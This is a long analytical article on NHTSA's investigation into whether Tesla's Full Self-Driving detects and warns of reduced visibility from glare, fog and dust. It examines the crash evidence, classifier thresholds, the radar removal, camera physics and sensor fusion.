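ODI wrote that in "each of these crashes" there was a vehicle ahead that FSD either failed to detect at all or detected and then lost. "These" most naturally refers to the "additional crashes" that ODI had found in Tesla's responses, which it mentions in the sentence directly before. A reader could easily take the remark to mean all nine crashes, particularly in the memo that opened the engineering analysis, where it comes soon after a sentence about the crashes ODI had reviewed.

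The memo that closed the preliminary evaluation supports the narrower reading. In it, the same two sentences come before NHTSA's general statement about the crashes it had reviewed, so "these crashes" can hardly refer to that statement.

The additional crashes are probably some or all of the five that NHTSA added to its original four, because four months later the agency still wrote of "nine known related crashes". The remark therefore probably does not cover the Rimrock crash. The Tesla in that crash did hit a stopped vehicle, but NHTSA has not said whether FSD had detected it.

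The finding matters, even if it applies to only a few crashes, because it links poor visibility to the impact. If FSD loses track of the car in front, it may treat the lane as empty and not brake. An alert would then be the last protection the system could offer, and in these crashes it came too late or not at all. The wording covers two different failures. If the software loses track of a car it had already detected, the sudden disappearance could signal a problem with the view, but the software has no such clue if it never detected the car.

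ODI has asked Tesla for material on each crash that could show which of these happened: video, a recreation of what the car's display would have shown just before the impact, and a graphic of FSD's planned path. If the display showed an empty lane while the camera was facing a stopped car, it would have falsely reassured a driver who glanced at it.

### What the reports can and cannot establish

The nine crashes are strong evidence that FSD can stay engaged in poor visibility without giving the driver a useful warning. Tesla's estimate that an update might have affected three of them also supports this, since the company would have had little reason to conclude that if the old software had worked as intended in all nine. NHTSA did not say whether the Rimrock crash was one of the three.

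The crashes cannot show how often FSD fails, partly because there is usually no crash to report when FSD notices glare early and alerts a driver who then slows down. A collection of crashes will therefore contain mostly failures even if the software succeeds nearly every time. ODI found a missed detection or a late alert in the crashes it reviewed, but this does not mean that FSD usually misses glare.

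The reporting rules also skew the data towards serious crashes, and Tesla's data may not capture every relevant case. ODI partly corrects for this in its July letter by asking Tesla for every crash in reduced visibility that caused any property damage, if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it. Tesla must include crashes that its car contributed to without touching anything, for example by braking suddenly in front of another driver.

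A crash counts as a reduced-visibility crash if the car detected the condition, if someone identified it afterwards, or if a consumer alleges it. A narrower search, limited to crashes in which the car itself flagged poor visibility, would leave out the crashes in which detection failed.

It is also difficult to show that an earlier alert would have prevented a given crash. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 65 miles an hour towards a stopped car, and the driver takes a second and a half to start braking hard on a dry road. If the alert comes two seconds before impact, the driver has about 50 feet left to brake, and the Tesla hits the other car at roughly 57 miles an hour. If the alert comes five seconds before, the Tesla stops with more than 100 feet to spare. Whether ODI can blame the software for a crash may therefore depend on a few seconds of data in the car's logs.

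The calculation assumes that the driver would have braked. At Rimrock, glare may have affected the driver's view as much as the camera's, and an alert would not have shown the driver that someone was standing in the road. It could still have prompted the driver to slow down, which would have made the impact less severe or allowed more time to see the people ahead. In dust or fog, a driver usually knows that visibility is poor but may not know that FSD is performing worse because of it.

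Glare and fog can hide a hazard from the driver as well as the camera, so in the visibility case ODI has to work out what each could see, and when. That question was easier in much of ODI's earlier work on Autopilot. For that investigation, it analysed 446 crashes in detail using video, event data recorders and logs. Across the investigation as a whole, NHTSA observed a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen.

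The logs may at least show what the car detected. ODI asked Tesla to sort the visibility alerts before each crash into visual alerts, audiovisual alerts, and "Non-Driver Facing" alerts, which the driver never received. If a car recorded an internal alert ten seconds before impact and showed the driver nothing, the software detected the problem in time but failed to warn the driver. If the log contains no alert but the video shows a washed-out road, the software more likely failed to detect the problem.

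## What Tesla's engineering record shows

The log from a crashed Tesla can show what that car's software detected, but not why Tesla designed the software as it did, how often it makes mistakes, or what the company's engineers knew about its weaknesses. Tesla's internal documents may contain the answers, but almost none are public, so outsiders have to rely on NHTSA's descriptions and questions, Tesla's release notes, and remarks by Elon Musk.

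### The removal of radar

Teslas used to have a forward-facing radar as well as cameras. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it was removing the radar from the Model 3 and Model Y, according to 凤凰网, and it named the camera-only system Tesla Vision. In 2022, it also began to drop ultrasonic sensors, which use sound to measure short distances, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*.

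NHTSA wrote that Tesla developed the degradation detection system when it began the move to cameras alone, and sent it to existing and new cars in a software update. Tesla therefore expected from the start that the cameras would sometimes lose their view. Building such a safeguard is ordinary engineering practice, and the dispute is over whether it works. The investigation reaches back to model year 2016, so it probably includes many cars built with a radar that FSD no longer uses.

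Electrek reported that some of Tesla's engineers opposed the removal and warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes, but that he overruled them. If the account is accurate, they had identified sun glare as a danger at least two and a half years before the Rimrock crash. However, the account is second-hand, and Electrek named no engineers and cited no tests. The disagreement alone also does not show that the engineers were right.

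Musk gave his reasons in direct messages to Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor-in-chief, who published them in 2025. Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than information, so a car would be safer with cameras alone. Lambert answered that high-definition radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that point.

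In the messages, Musk conceded that vision plus a kind of radar he believed Tesla could not get would be safer than vision alone, but he denied that the radar Tesla had been using made its cars safer. Lambert later wrote in Electrek that Musk had privately admitted that radar plus vision is safer, which omits the second point. Musk may have been wrong on either point, but the messages do not show that he removed a sensor he thought was making the cars safer. NHTSA has not alleged that FSD is defective because it lacks radar.

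### "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document with this title in response to the agency's first information request, made in November 2024. According to Electrek, the title had never appeared in public before NHTSA's July 2026 letter. NHTSA wrote in the letter that the document "appears particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system. The agency also connected it with Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and with the conditions in the nine crashes.

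This description comes from people who have the document, and it is the only reliable public information about what the document contains. Its author, date and conclusions are unknown. Electrek acknowledged that "we don't know what's in" it, but wrote a few sentences later that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches situations that cameras miss. The title doesn't show whether the document reports test results, makes a proposal or argues against one.

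The date of "Radar Saves Us" may matter most. The document could show what Tesla knew when it removed the radar if it was written before May 2021, or be evidence of what Tesla learned later if it was written after the Rimrock crash. NHTSA asked Tesla for the creation date, authors and revision history of every document in its response. For "Radar Saves Us" it also demanded emails, meeting notes, chat messages, task-tracking entries, test records and the source of any data. With these, investigators could see who read the document, whether anyone disputed it, and whether Tesla changed the detection system as a result.

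Under the *Wheels* test, a vehicle can be defective whether or not the manufacturer knew of the problem. Tesla's knowledge affects when its duty to report a defect began and whether it should have recalled the cars sooner. Electrek therefore overstated the legal role of that knowledge when it argued that proof of it is what would turn the engineering analysis into a recall.

Internal records are better evidence about design because they can show which alert threshold Tesla chose, which alternatives it rejected, and whether it accepted some missed detections to reduce false alarms. But Tesla chose which records to give NHTSA in answer to particular questions, and NHTSA has publicly discussed only a few of them. A single document may record one engineer's view in a long argument. A company that tests its product thoroughly will also have more written evidence of its faults than one that hardly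 tests.

In December 2024, Tesla requested confidential treatment "in perpetuity" for the marked parts of its first response. Tesla said these parts included an assessment of one crash or similar incident and an analysis of how effective FSD was. It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own technology, and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. Tesla's answer on warnings and alerts had a separate deadline, which NHTSA (2024) had extended to 31 January 2025.

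Even less is public about later exchanges. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla handed over a response during meetings and claimed confidentiality for all of it, so no public version exists. Another request, in December 2025, covered data on 22 incidents, and one on 9 March 2026, nine days before the upgrade, covered eight. NHTSA had evidently looked at more incidents than the nine it counted. The six recent ones it is still analysing may come from these batches, but it has not said so.

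Such claims are lawful and routine, and ODI can still use the material. But because of them, nobody outside NHTSA and Tesla can check whether the agency's short summaries are fair to the company.

### How the detection system works

The degradation detection system is a classifier, meaning software that sorts inputs into categories. It sorts camera images into, roughly, "the view is good enough" and "the view is too poor". NHTSA's questions about confidence values and thresholds suggest how it works.

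First, a neural network processes the images and produces a score for how likely it is that poor visibility is impairing the system. The software then compares the score with one or more thresholds. In a hypothetical example with scores from 0 to 1, FSD might continue at 0.3, alert the driver above 0.6, and disengage and hand over control above 0.9. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the real thresholds, and for any conditions the system cannot recognise.

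The software also needs a rule for how long a bad view must last before it alerts the driver. Tesla's newer cars process 36 frames a second, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2024.39.15* (2024), so each frame lasts about 0.03 seconds. A flash of sun between two trees might spoil a few frames and end before a driver could react. If the software waits for two seconds of bad images before it raises an alert, it will ignore such flashes, but a car at 70 miles an hour will travel about 205 feet in that time. A late alert can therefore result from a deliberate delay as well as from poor image recognition.

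A classifier of this kind learns from example images labelled by people or other software. If the examples include many sunsets but few dust clouds, the classifier may do well on glare and badly on dust. This is why NHTSA's questions about fog, glare and dust in the training data matter. The agency also asked for the dates when Tesla changed or expanded the data, and for ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the software.

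In the July letter, NHTSA named two versions of the software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, without explaining how they differ. Ranker is probably the newer one, since "legacy" usually means an older system and NHTSA asked whether Ranker was on each car that crashed. Ranker could be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, but NHTSA did not say so.

The counts that NHTSA requested for each version fall into four groups:

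| | The view is too poor | The view is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags a problem | True positive, a correct detection | False positive, a false alarm |
| Software flags nothing | False negative, a miss | True negative, correctly no flag |

The agency also asked when and why Tesla had adjusted the threshold.

### Why fewer false alarms can mean more misses

A detector can be accurate by ordinary standards and still produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous conditions are rare. Suppose FSD drives for a million minutes, and the cameras' view is dangerously poor in 100 of them. A detector that catches 95 percent of those minutes will raise 95 true alarms. If it raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the 999,900 safe minutes, it will produce 9,999 false alarms, or about 105 for every true one.

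Someone who uses FSD for an hour a day would get a false alarm about every 100 minutes of driving and a true alert about twice a year. Most people would soon stop taking the alerts seriously.

The designers' simplest response is to raise the threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence before it flags a problem. The table shows how this might work over the same million minutes. The rates are illustrative because Tesla's are not public.

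| Threshold | Share of dangerous minutes caught | False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Medium | 85% | 0.1% | 85 | 15 | 1,000 | 12 |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 70 | 30 | 100 | 1.4 |

With the high threshold, the alerts are far more believable, and the driver goes about 167 hours between false alarms. But the software misses six times as many dangerous minutes as with the low threshold.

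Customer feedback also encourages a company to make the detector less sensitive. Drivers notice every false alarm and can complain about it, but they usually do not notice a miss, because no message appears and most misses do not end in a crash. A company that responded conscientiously to complaints could therefore end up with a detector that misses too much, without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

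Some evidence suggests that Tesla has worked to reduce false reactions. Its release notes for FSD version 12.6, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.25.10 (FSD 12.6)* (2024), list better behaviour on city streets that "reduces false slowdowns". The notes do not connect these slowdowns with glare or fog, so they are not evidence that Tesla made the visibility detector less sensitive. Tesla's answer to NHTSA's question about such tradeoffs, which covers updates since April 2023, should show whether it did. Tesla also changed the colour and sound of the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024, but this altered how the car warns the driver, not necessarily when.

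The ratio of false alarms to true alerts depends heavily on what Tesla counts as a bad view. If it counts any noticeable glare, minutes with a bad view might make up 1 percent of driving. In a million minutes of driving, the low-threshold detector would then catch 9,500 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, only slightly more than one for each true alert. But many of the true alerts would be for glare that posed no real danger, and drivers might find those as annoying as false alarms.

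Error counts can also be misleading if the test images do not resemble ordinary driving. Suppose Tesla tested the same detector on 10,000 bad images and 10,000 good ones. It would flag 9,500 of the bad images and 100 of the good ones, so about 99 percent of its flags would be correct. On the road, where bad views are rare, fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be correct. NHTSA's question about the make-up of the datasets is therefore as important as its question about the counts.

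Counting the detector's misses on the road is even harder, because someone has to find cases where the view was poor and the software did not detect it. Tesla states in *Article 39*, a page of FSD safety statistics, that it cannot yet directly sort its fleet-wide data by weather or lighting. It could still label samples of video by hand or use weather records for particular places, but it may not know how often the detector fails across the whole fleet.

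Tesla could also reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. A better classifier, for example one trained on more varied images, can reduce both false alarms and missed detections. The software could also use the time and the car's position and heading to predict when the sun is likely to shine into the front cameras. Or it could respond in stages, slowing slightly at a moderate score and sounding an alert only at a high one. Tesla may already do some of this, and NHTSA should be able to tell from the company's answers about the software's logic.

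### The update begun in June 2024

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the Rimrock crash. The crash, or the work of reporting it, probably prompted the update. The dates alone do not prove this, but NHTSA also wrote that its findings included information on "updates made in response to known subject crashes".

NHTSA gave the starting date of one update and did not say whether Tesla had improved the system between 2021 and 2024. Its account therefore does not establish Electrek's conclusion that Tesla "only started fixing the problem" after reporting a fatal crash. Starting a repair after a crash also does not prove that the old version was defective, since a careful manufacturer would look for improvements even if it was not.

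The release date would be more informative, because the update could protect drivers only after it was installed in their cars. In March 2026, almost 21 months after the work began, NHTSA still did not have that date. Tesla had given NHTSA an estimate that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes had it been installed at the time.

A crash that the update would have "affected" might still have happened. NHTSA did not describe Tesla's method, but Tesla may have run the recorded video from each crash through the new software to see when it would have flagged a problem. If the old software had alerted the driver one second before impact and the new software would have done so four seconds before, the update would have affected the crash. Whether it would have prevented the crash depends on how the driver would have used the extra three seconds. Because the method is unknown,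 the update might have prevented anywhere from zero to three of the crashes.

In the other six crashes, perhaps the new software would also have missed the glare or fog, or would have detected it no earlier than the old version did. Tesla might also have lacked the data to make an estimate for some of them. Electrek took the figure to mean that, by Tesla's own account, the fix would not have helped in most of the crashes. This is the most natural reading, but it holds only if Tesla could analyse all nine.

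Three out of nine does not establish a success rate of one third. Even if the nine crashes were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 70 percent. The sample is also far from random, because ODI counted these crashes as cases in which detection or warning had failed. They therefore cannot show how the update handles glare that the old software detected correctly, and a new version may miss some of that glare.

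When a software change breaks something that used to work, engineers call it a regression. NHTSA found that Tesla's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a metric for performance related to the detection system, and it asked Tesla to define the term. Under the usual definition, a count of regressions measures only whether a new version is worse than an old one. If the old detector missed most dust clouds, the new one could miss the same clouds and have no regressions. NHTSA also asked for validation tests in reduced visibility from before and after the 2021 change, which could show how well the first camera-only version performed.

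NHTSA's concern extends to the updated detection system, but the agency did not identify any crash in which the updated version had failed. It could hardly have done so without knowing which cars had the update. The only evidence about the update in NHTSA's memos is Tesla's estimate. The public evidence against the newer software is therefore much weaker than the evidence against the old version.

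### The photon-counting claim

On its quarterly earnings call in April 2025, Tesla claimed a breakthrough against glare. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras.

The name likely means that the neural network receives raw readings from the camera sensor. It probably does not mean that the cameras register individual photons, which requires specialised sensors. Each pixel in a digital camera collects light during the exposure and turns it into a number. A processor normally adjusts these numbers to make a picture that looks right to people, which can lose detail in very bright or dark areas. Driving software does not need such a picture, so it could skip this step.

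Suppose a sensor records brightness from 0 to 4,095, and the processor compresses this to a scale of 0 to 255 by merging every 16 raw levels into one. A pale lorry at 3,985 and the glaring sky behind it at 3,998 would both become 249, making the lorry indistinguishable from the sky. In the raw readings, the lorry is still slightly darker, and a neural network might detect the difference across many pixels. But if the light is so strong that both reach 4,095, the sensor's maximum, the raw readings are identical too.

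If this is how Tesla's method works, it could reduce FSD's sensitivity to glare but not eliminate it. It would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera. NHTSA's summary of Tesla's claim mentions only glare.

Photon counting is supposed to improve what FSD can perceive in bright light, while the update begun in June 2024 appears to concern FSD's ability to detect when it cannot perceive enough. A change to one may still require a change to the other. If FSD can drive safely in glare that used to blind it, the old detector may give needless alarms, and Tesla might raise the threshold. If Tesla raised it too far, the detector would miss glare that still blinds the cameras. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted the thresholds of either Vision Failsafe version because of photon counting.

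In July 2026, 15 months after the investor call, NHTSA was still asking Tesla which hardware and FSD versions had photon counting, which could use it, and which would receive it later. It also requested Tesla's tests in reduced visibility. Without this information, the claim is not evidence that the 3.2 million cars in the investigation perform well in glare. Some may lack photon counting, and Tesla has not shown publicly how well it works.

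### Weather and visibility in later FSD releases

Tesla's release notes show what the company chose to announce, usually in a few words and without test results. Tessie's copy of the December 2024 notes for version 13.2.1 lists "Improved camera cleaning" and a lower "photon-to-control latency". This latency is the delay between light reaching the camera and the car reacting, and is not the same as photon counting.

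Better camera cleaning should help when water or dirt covers the glass, but it cannot remove fog or sun glare. NHTSA defined reduced visibility as conditions the car cannot clear, so the change probably has little effect on the alleged defect. NHTSA still asked for details of the change, perhaps because a dirty windscreen can make glare worse.

Tesla sent version 12.6 to cars with its older Hardware 3 computer later the same month. Not Tesla App's *2024.45.25.15 (FSD 12.6.1) Official Tesla Release Notes* lists a feature called "Camera Visibility Detection" in the software package with version 12.6.1. NHTSA did not mention the feature in its July letter, and despite its name, it may have no connection with Vision Failsafe.

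Drivers' reports cannot replace tests. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13.2.9 performs better in rainy conditions* (2025) describes a trip through a heavy downpour during which the "FSD degraded" message never appeared. The site treated this as a sign of progress. It could be, if the cameras still had a good view, but the message would also not have appeared if the detector had missed the rain. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the camera images with what FSD detected on the road.

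Version 15 is the largest recent change. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tesla began sending it to customers on 21 November 2026 and planned a wider release in December. At first, only recent Model Y cars in the United States and Canada received it, according to *Tesla FSD v15 startet* (Schock, 2026). Most of the vehicles in NHTSA's case were therefore still running older software in late November.

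The new version has a redesigned vision encoder, the part of the neural network that turns camera images into information about the road. Tesla says the redesign has made its critical intervention rate, a measure of how often a human has to step in, 25 times better. Faisal noted that the company had published neither the underlying rate nor the data. The figure also appears to be an average, so even if it is right, FSD could have improved greatly in clear weather but little in fog. Drivers who do not realise that the cameras are blinded may also not intervene, so the rate would leave out some failures.

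A Chinese blogger's summary, *FSD v15推送 危险场景应对能力提升25倍* (smoothY蓝波, 2026), lists smoother speed control in conditions such as rain and better recognition of standing water among the announced changes. Neither change is described as helping the car detect blinded cameras sooner or warn the driver earlier.

Reality View may be the feature most relevant to the driver's understanding. It shows a realistic moving picture of the car's surroundings on the central screen. Generative AI fills gaps in the camera images, according to Schock. The Chinese technology site 极果 reported in *特斯拉FSD V15再现神操作，能看穿浓雾，还原路况？* (2026) that owners found the picture could show a clear road in fog too thick for them to see through. It said the software estimates visibility in each part of the image, extracts what it can of the road and vehicles, and generates a new scene without the fog, but it gave no source for these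 technical details.

Such a picture could help the driver if the software has correctly detected the car ahead. If it has missed the car, the driver might see a sharp, convincing image of an empty lane, with no fog on the screen to suggest uncertainty. 极果 advised drivers to keep watching the road because the generated image may lag behind events.

NHTSA wrote its July letter before version 15 came out, but one of its requests may cover the new software. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe any change related to the alleged defect that Tesla might introduce within the next 120 days. That period ended on 30 October if counted from the date of the letter. If it is counted from 23 September, the extended deadline for Tesla's answer, it runs until 21 January 2027 and includes the release of version 15.

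## Why fog, dust and glare blind a camera, and what radar could add

A new release of FSD can change how the software interprets camera images, but not how much light from the road reaches the cameras. Fog and dust weaken that light before it reaches the car, while glare degrades the image at the windscreen or inside the camera. These effects physically limit what any camera can capture, including Tesla's, but only tests can show how close FSD comes to those limits.

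### How fog and dust hide objects

A camera picks out a car by its contrast, the difference in brightness between the car and whatever is behind it. Fog lowers this contrast because its droplets scatter away some of the light coming from the car before it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, and this "airlight" adds a pale haze to the image. The farther away the car is, the weaker its direct light and the brighter the airlight (*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, 2025).

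In uniform daytime fog, one number determines both effects. The extinction coefficient, β, expresses how strongly each metre of fog weakens light, and contrast falls exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C₀ × exp(−βd)

Here C₀ is the object's contrast in clear air and d is its distance in metres. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) defines the visual range V as the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 2 percent. Setting exp(−βV) to 0.02 gives V = 3.912/β.

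If the visual range is 100 metres, β is about 0.039 per metre, and an object 50 metres away keeps about 14 percent of its contrast. In clear air, a dark car with a brightness of 0.1 stands out against a background of 0.8. Its brightness in the image rises to about 0.70 through 50 metres of this fog, and to 0.79 through 100 metres, which nearly matches the background.

Some studies, including *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes, use a threshold of 5 percent, which gives a visual range of about 3/β. Fog with a visual range of 100 metres at the 2 percent threshold has a range of only 77 metres at 5 percent, so two test reports can give different figures for the same fog.

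Much of what counts as fog does little to obscure a camera's view. Fog officially begins when visibility drops below 1 kilometre, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). At that visibility, an object 60 metres away keeps more than 80 percent of its contrast.

Dust follows the same formula but often comes in clouds with distinct edges. If β is 0.2 inside a dust cloud 20 metres thick, anything behind the cloud keeps less than 2 percent of its contrast, even though the air on both sides is clear. A car at 65 miles an hour crosses the cloud in 0.7 seconds, so software that recognises dust only once the car is inside has almost no time to warn the driver.

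### How visibility limits safe speed

A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 65 miles an hour, or 29 metres per second, braking hard at 7 metres per second squared takes about 60 metres. In fog with a visual range of 100 metres, a stopped car 60 metres away keeps only about 9 percent of its contrast. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds 44 metres, making the total 104 metres, which is longer than the visual range.

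The table shows the highest speed at which a car could still stop for a stationary object. The last column assumes that the software needs 10 percent of the original contrast to detect the object. This threshold is illustrative, because Tesla's is not public.

| Visual range | Stopping within the visual range, no reaction time | Same, with 1.5 seconds' reaction time | With reaction time, if detection needs 10% contrast |
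|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 118 mph | 97 mph | 70 mph |
| 100 m | 84 mph | 63 mph | 45 mph |
| 50 m | 59 mph | 40 mph | 28 mph |
| 25 m | 42 mph | 25 mph | 16 mph |

When the visual range falls from 100 to 50 metres, the safe speed, allowing for reaction time, drops by more than a third. The contrast the software needs matters about as much. If a detector needs 10 percent contrast, the safe speed in 100-metre fog falls from 63 to 45 miles an hour.

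At highway speed in such fog, a driver who waits for the software to detect a stopped car will probably hit it, so a useful alert has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle comes into range. This is one reason NHTSA can treat the warning as a separate problem from FSD's ability to recognise cars.

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect objects in poor visibility, and for the visibility or fog density in each test, where known. With those figures, ODI could make the same kind of table for FSD and compare it with how fast the cars drove.

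### Saturation and stray light

A low sun can ruin an image even in clear air. For example, it can saturate pixels, which means they reach their maximum value and lose all detail. The camera can shorten the exposure to avoid this, but shaded parts of the road then get darker and may be lost in the sensor's noise.

How well a camera copes with glare depends on its dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest things it can record together. *ISETHDR* (2024), a study of simulated driving scenes, reports that lights in a night scene can be up to 100,000 times as bright as nearby dark areas, which is more than most sensors can capture in one exposure. Some newer sensors reach a million to one, or 120 decibels, according to Imatest's *Measuring the impact of flare light on dynamic range* (2018). But Imatest, which sells image-testing software, found that complete cameras rarely come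 close to that.

The lens often limits the range of brightness a camera can record. Some light bounces between the glass surfaces, the lens barrel and the sensor, and lands in the wrong part of the image. This stray light, called veiling glare, lowers contrast across the whole picture. In *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging*, Talvala, Adams and colleagues estimated that a good digital camera could record a range of about a million to one if the scene contained a single point of light, but only about 500 to one if a bright area filled half the view. In *Optical veiling glare limitations to in-camera scene radiance measurements*, McCann and Rizzi (2006) put the range at only about 25 to one in the worst kind of test scene.

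Those were old, ordinary cameras, so the figures do not carry over to a Tesla, though the mechanism does. Imatest's *Image Flare and Dynamic Range from two images* (2022) notes that car makers increasingly use sensors so good that stray light, rather than the sensor, limits image quality. Scratches and dust on the optics also scatter light, as does a dirty windscreen in front of the camera. The sun can cause glare even when it is out of the picture, because light from outside the field of view can still enter the lens and scatter.

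NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes light that the camera can handle by adjusting its exposure. Adjusting exposure works for saturation but not for stray light. McCann Imaging's *Glare Spread Function (GSF)* explains that the added glare stays the same fraction of the scene's light at every exposure. The image can therefore be washed out even when the exposure is set correctly.

Musk has presented photon counting as the answer. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026) describes two images he posted in May. The sun washes out the first, while cars and lane markings are plainly visible in the second, which Tesla processed from raw sensor data. The images are decent evidence that the sensor recorded detail in that scene that ordinary processing would have discarded, but they don't show what happens when the sensor saturates or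 stray light swamps the detail.

Stray light also adds noise that processing cannot simply subtract, because photons arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N. If a patch of road sends 1,000 photons to each pixel and a pedestrian in front of it sends 800, the difference of 200 is about six times the random variation of 32. If glare adds 15,000 photons to every pixel, the difference is still 200, but the variation rises to about 126.

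Software can recover some of this by averaging over many pixels, so a nearby lorry may still be detectable when a distant pedestrian is not. Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting in July 2025 but asked the agency to keep the marked parts confidential.

### Why radar passes through fog and lidar does not

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. Car radars commonly work at about 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. A typical fog droplet is around a hundredth of a millimetre across. This is much larger than a wavelength of visible light, so the droplet scatters light strongly. But it is hundreds of times smaller than the radar's wavelength, so radar waves pass almost undisturbed.

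The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes a formula for radio signal loss in fog. According to its *Attenuation due to clouds and fog* (2023), thick fog with a visibility of about 50 metres holds around half a gram of liquid water per cubic metre. In such fog at 10 °C, the formula gives a loss of about 1.6 decibels per kilometre at 77 gigahertz, while visible light loses about 340 decibels per kilometre.

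Lidar uses infrared light, usually with a wavelength of about 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres. That is still smaller than most fog droplets, so fog weakens a lidar pulse about as much as visible light. The pulse also has to cross the fog twice, on the way out and back. For an object 50 metres away in this fog, the differences are very large:

| | Camera | Lidar | 77 GHz radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | about 0.5 micrometres | 0.9 or 1.55 micrometres | 3.9 millimetres |
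| Path through the fog | 50 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| Share of signal that survives | 2% | about 0.04% | about 96% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to lidar, which supplies its own light and can distinguish the echo of nearby fog from the later echo of a car. It works in the dark, and a low sun interferes with it less than with a camera. But *FogDrive* shows in simulation that in dense fog, reflections from droplets close to the sensor add clutter and the usable range falls sharply. Musk has said that lidar works poorly in snow, rain and dust, and the physics largely supports that criticism for fog and dust. A Waymo executive quoted in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) says lidar and radar matter for safety "under all conditions", but in thick fog the company's case for using both rests mainly on radar.

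Radar should also pass through most dust, because the grains are far smaller than its wavelength. Sunlight does not blind it either. Its main weakness is coarse resolution. An antenna 10 centimetres wide produces a beam roughly 2 degrees across, or almost 4 metres wide at 100 metres, which is slightly more than a highway lane. A camera with 1,280 pixels across a 50-degree view can distinguish points about 7 centimetres apart at the same distance.

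Older car radars are particularly poor at judging height. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, pointed out that manhole covers and overpasses could confuse them, InsideEVs reported. When Tesla still relied on radar, it told Fortune (2016) that the bottom of a soda can could look like a large, dangerous object to radar. The company planned to list harmless signs and bridges so that its cars would not brake for them.

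Stationary objects are hard for radar for a related reason. Radar uses the change in an echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching, so a moving car stands out from the background. A stopped car, a road sign and a bridge all approach at the Tesla's own speed, so radar can separate them only by direction, which it measures poorly. Designers have therefore often made their systems discount echoes from stationary objects to avoid needless braking.

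The Rimrock crash, in which the Tesla hit a stopped Toyota and a pedestrian, would have been a hard case for radar. The kind of radar that Tesla removed might have registered the Toyota but ignored it because it was stopped. *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (Cheng and Cao, 2025) also found, in an experiment with people and cars, that strong reflections from a car could drown out the weaker ones from a person. Radar would probably have been more useful in the crashes where, according to NHTSA, FSD lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle, provided that those vehicles were moving, but NHTSA has not said whether they were.

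Newer "imaging" radars have much finer angular resolution, so they should distinguish a stopped car from a bridge more reliably. The consultancy IDTechEx compares their output to lidar images, in contrast to the ambiguous scans of older radars. The weaknesses of a 2021 Tesla radar are therefore a poor guide to what a radar fitted today could do.

### Whether adding radar makes a car less safe

Musk argued for removing radar on the grounds that it added more noise than information, but his objection extends beyond radar's particular faults. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) reported that he argued in 2025 that lidar and radar make cars less safe through "sensor contention", asking which sensor wins when they disagree. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reported a similar argument from Karpathy, who said in 2021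 that Tesla's vision system was a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise".

As a general claim about sensors, this is wrong. Let a camera and a radar each estimate the distance to the car ahead, with independent errors that average out to zero and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise sensor counts for more. The variance of the result is

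σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

This equals σ₁² multiplied by σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), a fraction smaller than one, so the combination is more precise than the camera alone and, by the same reasoning, than the radar alone. If the camera's typical error is 2 metres and the radar's is 1 metre, the combined error is about 0.89 metres, so adding the noisier camera still improves slightly on the radar.

Even if Karpathy's figure is right and means that the radar's typical error was a hundred times larger than the camera's, adding radar with the correct weight would still reduce the error by about 0.005 percent. Such a small improvement would be a good reason to save the money, but not a reason to think radar makes the car less safe.

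But the weights have to be right. A plain average of the two estimates in the example has an error of about 1.12 metres, which is worse than the radar alone. In a reply to Karpathy, sci-blog's *Data fusion* (2021) argued that an engineer should weigh measurements rather than drop them.

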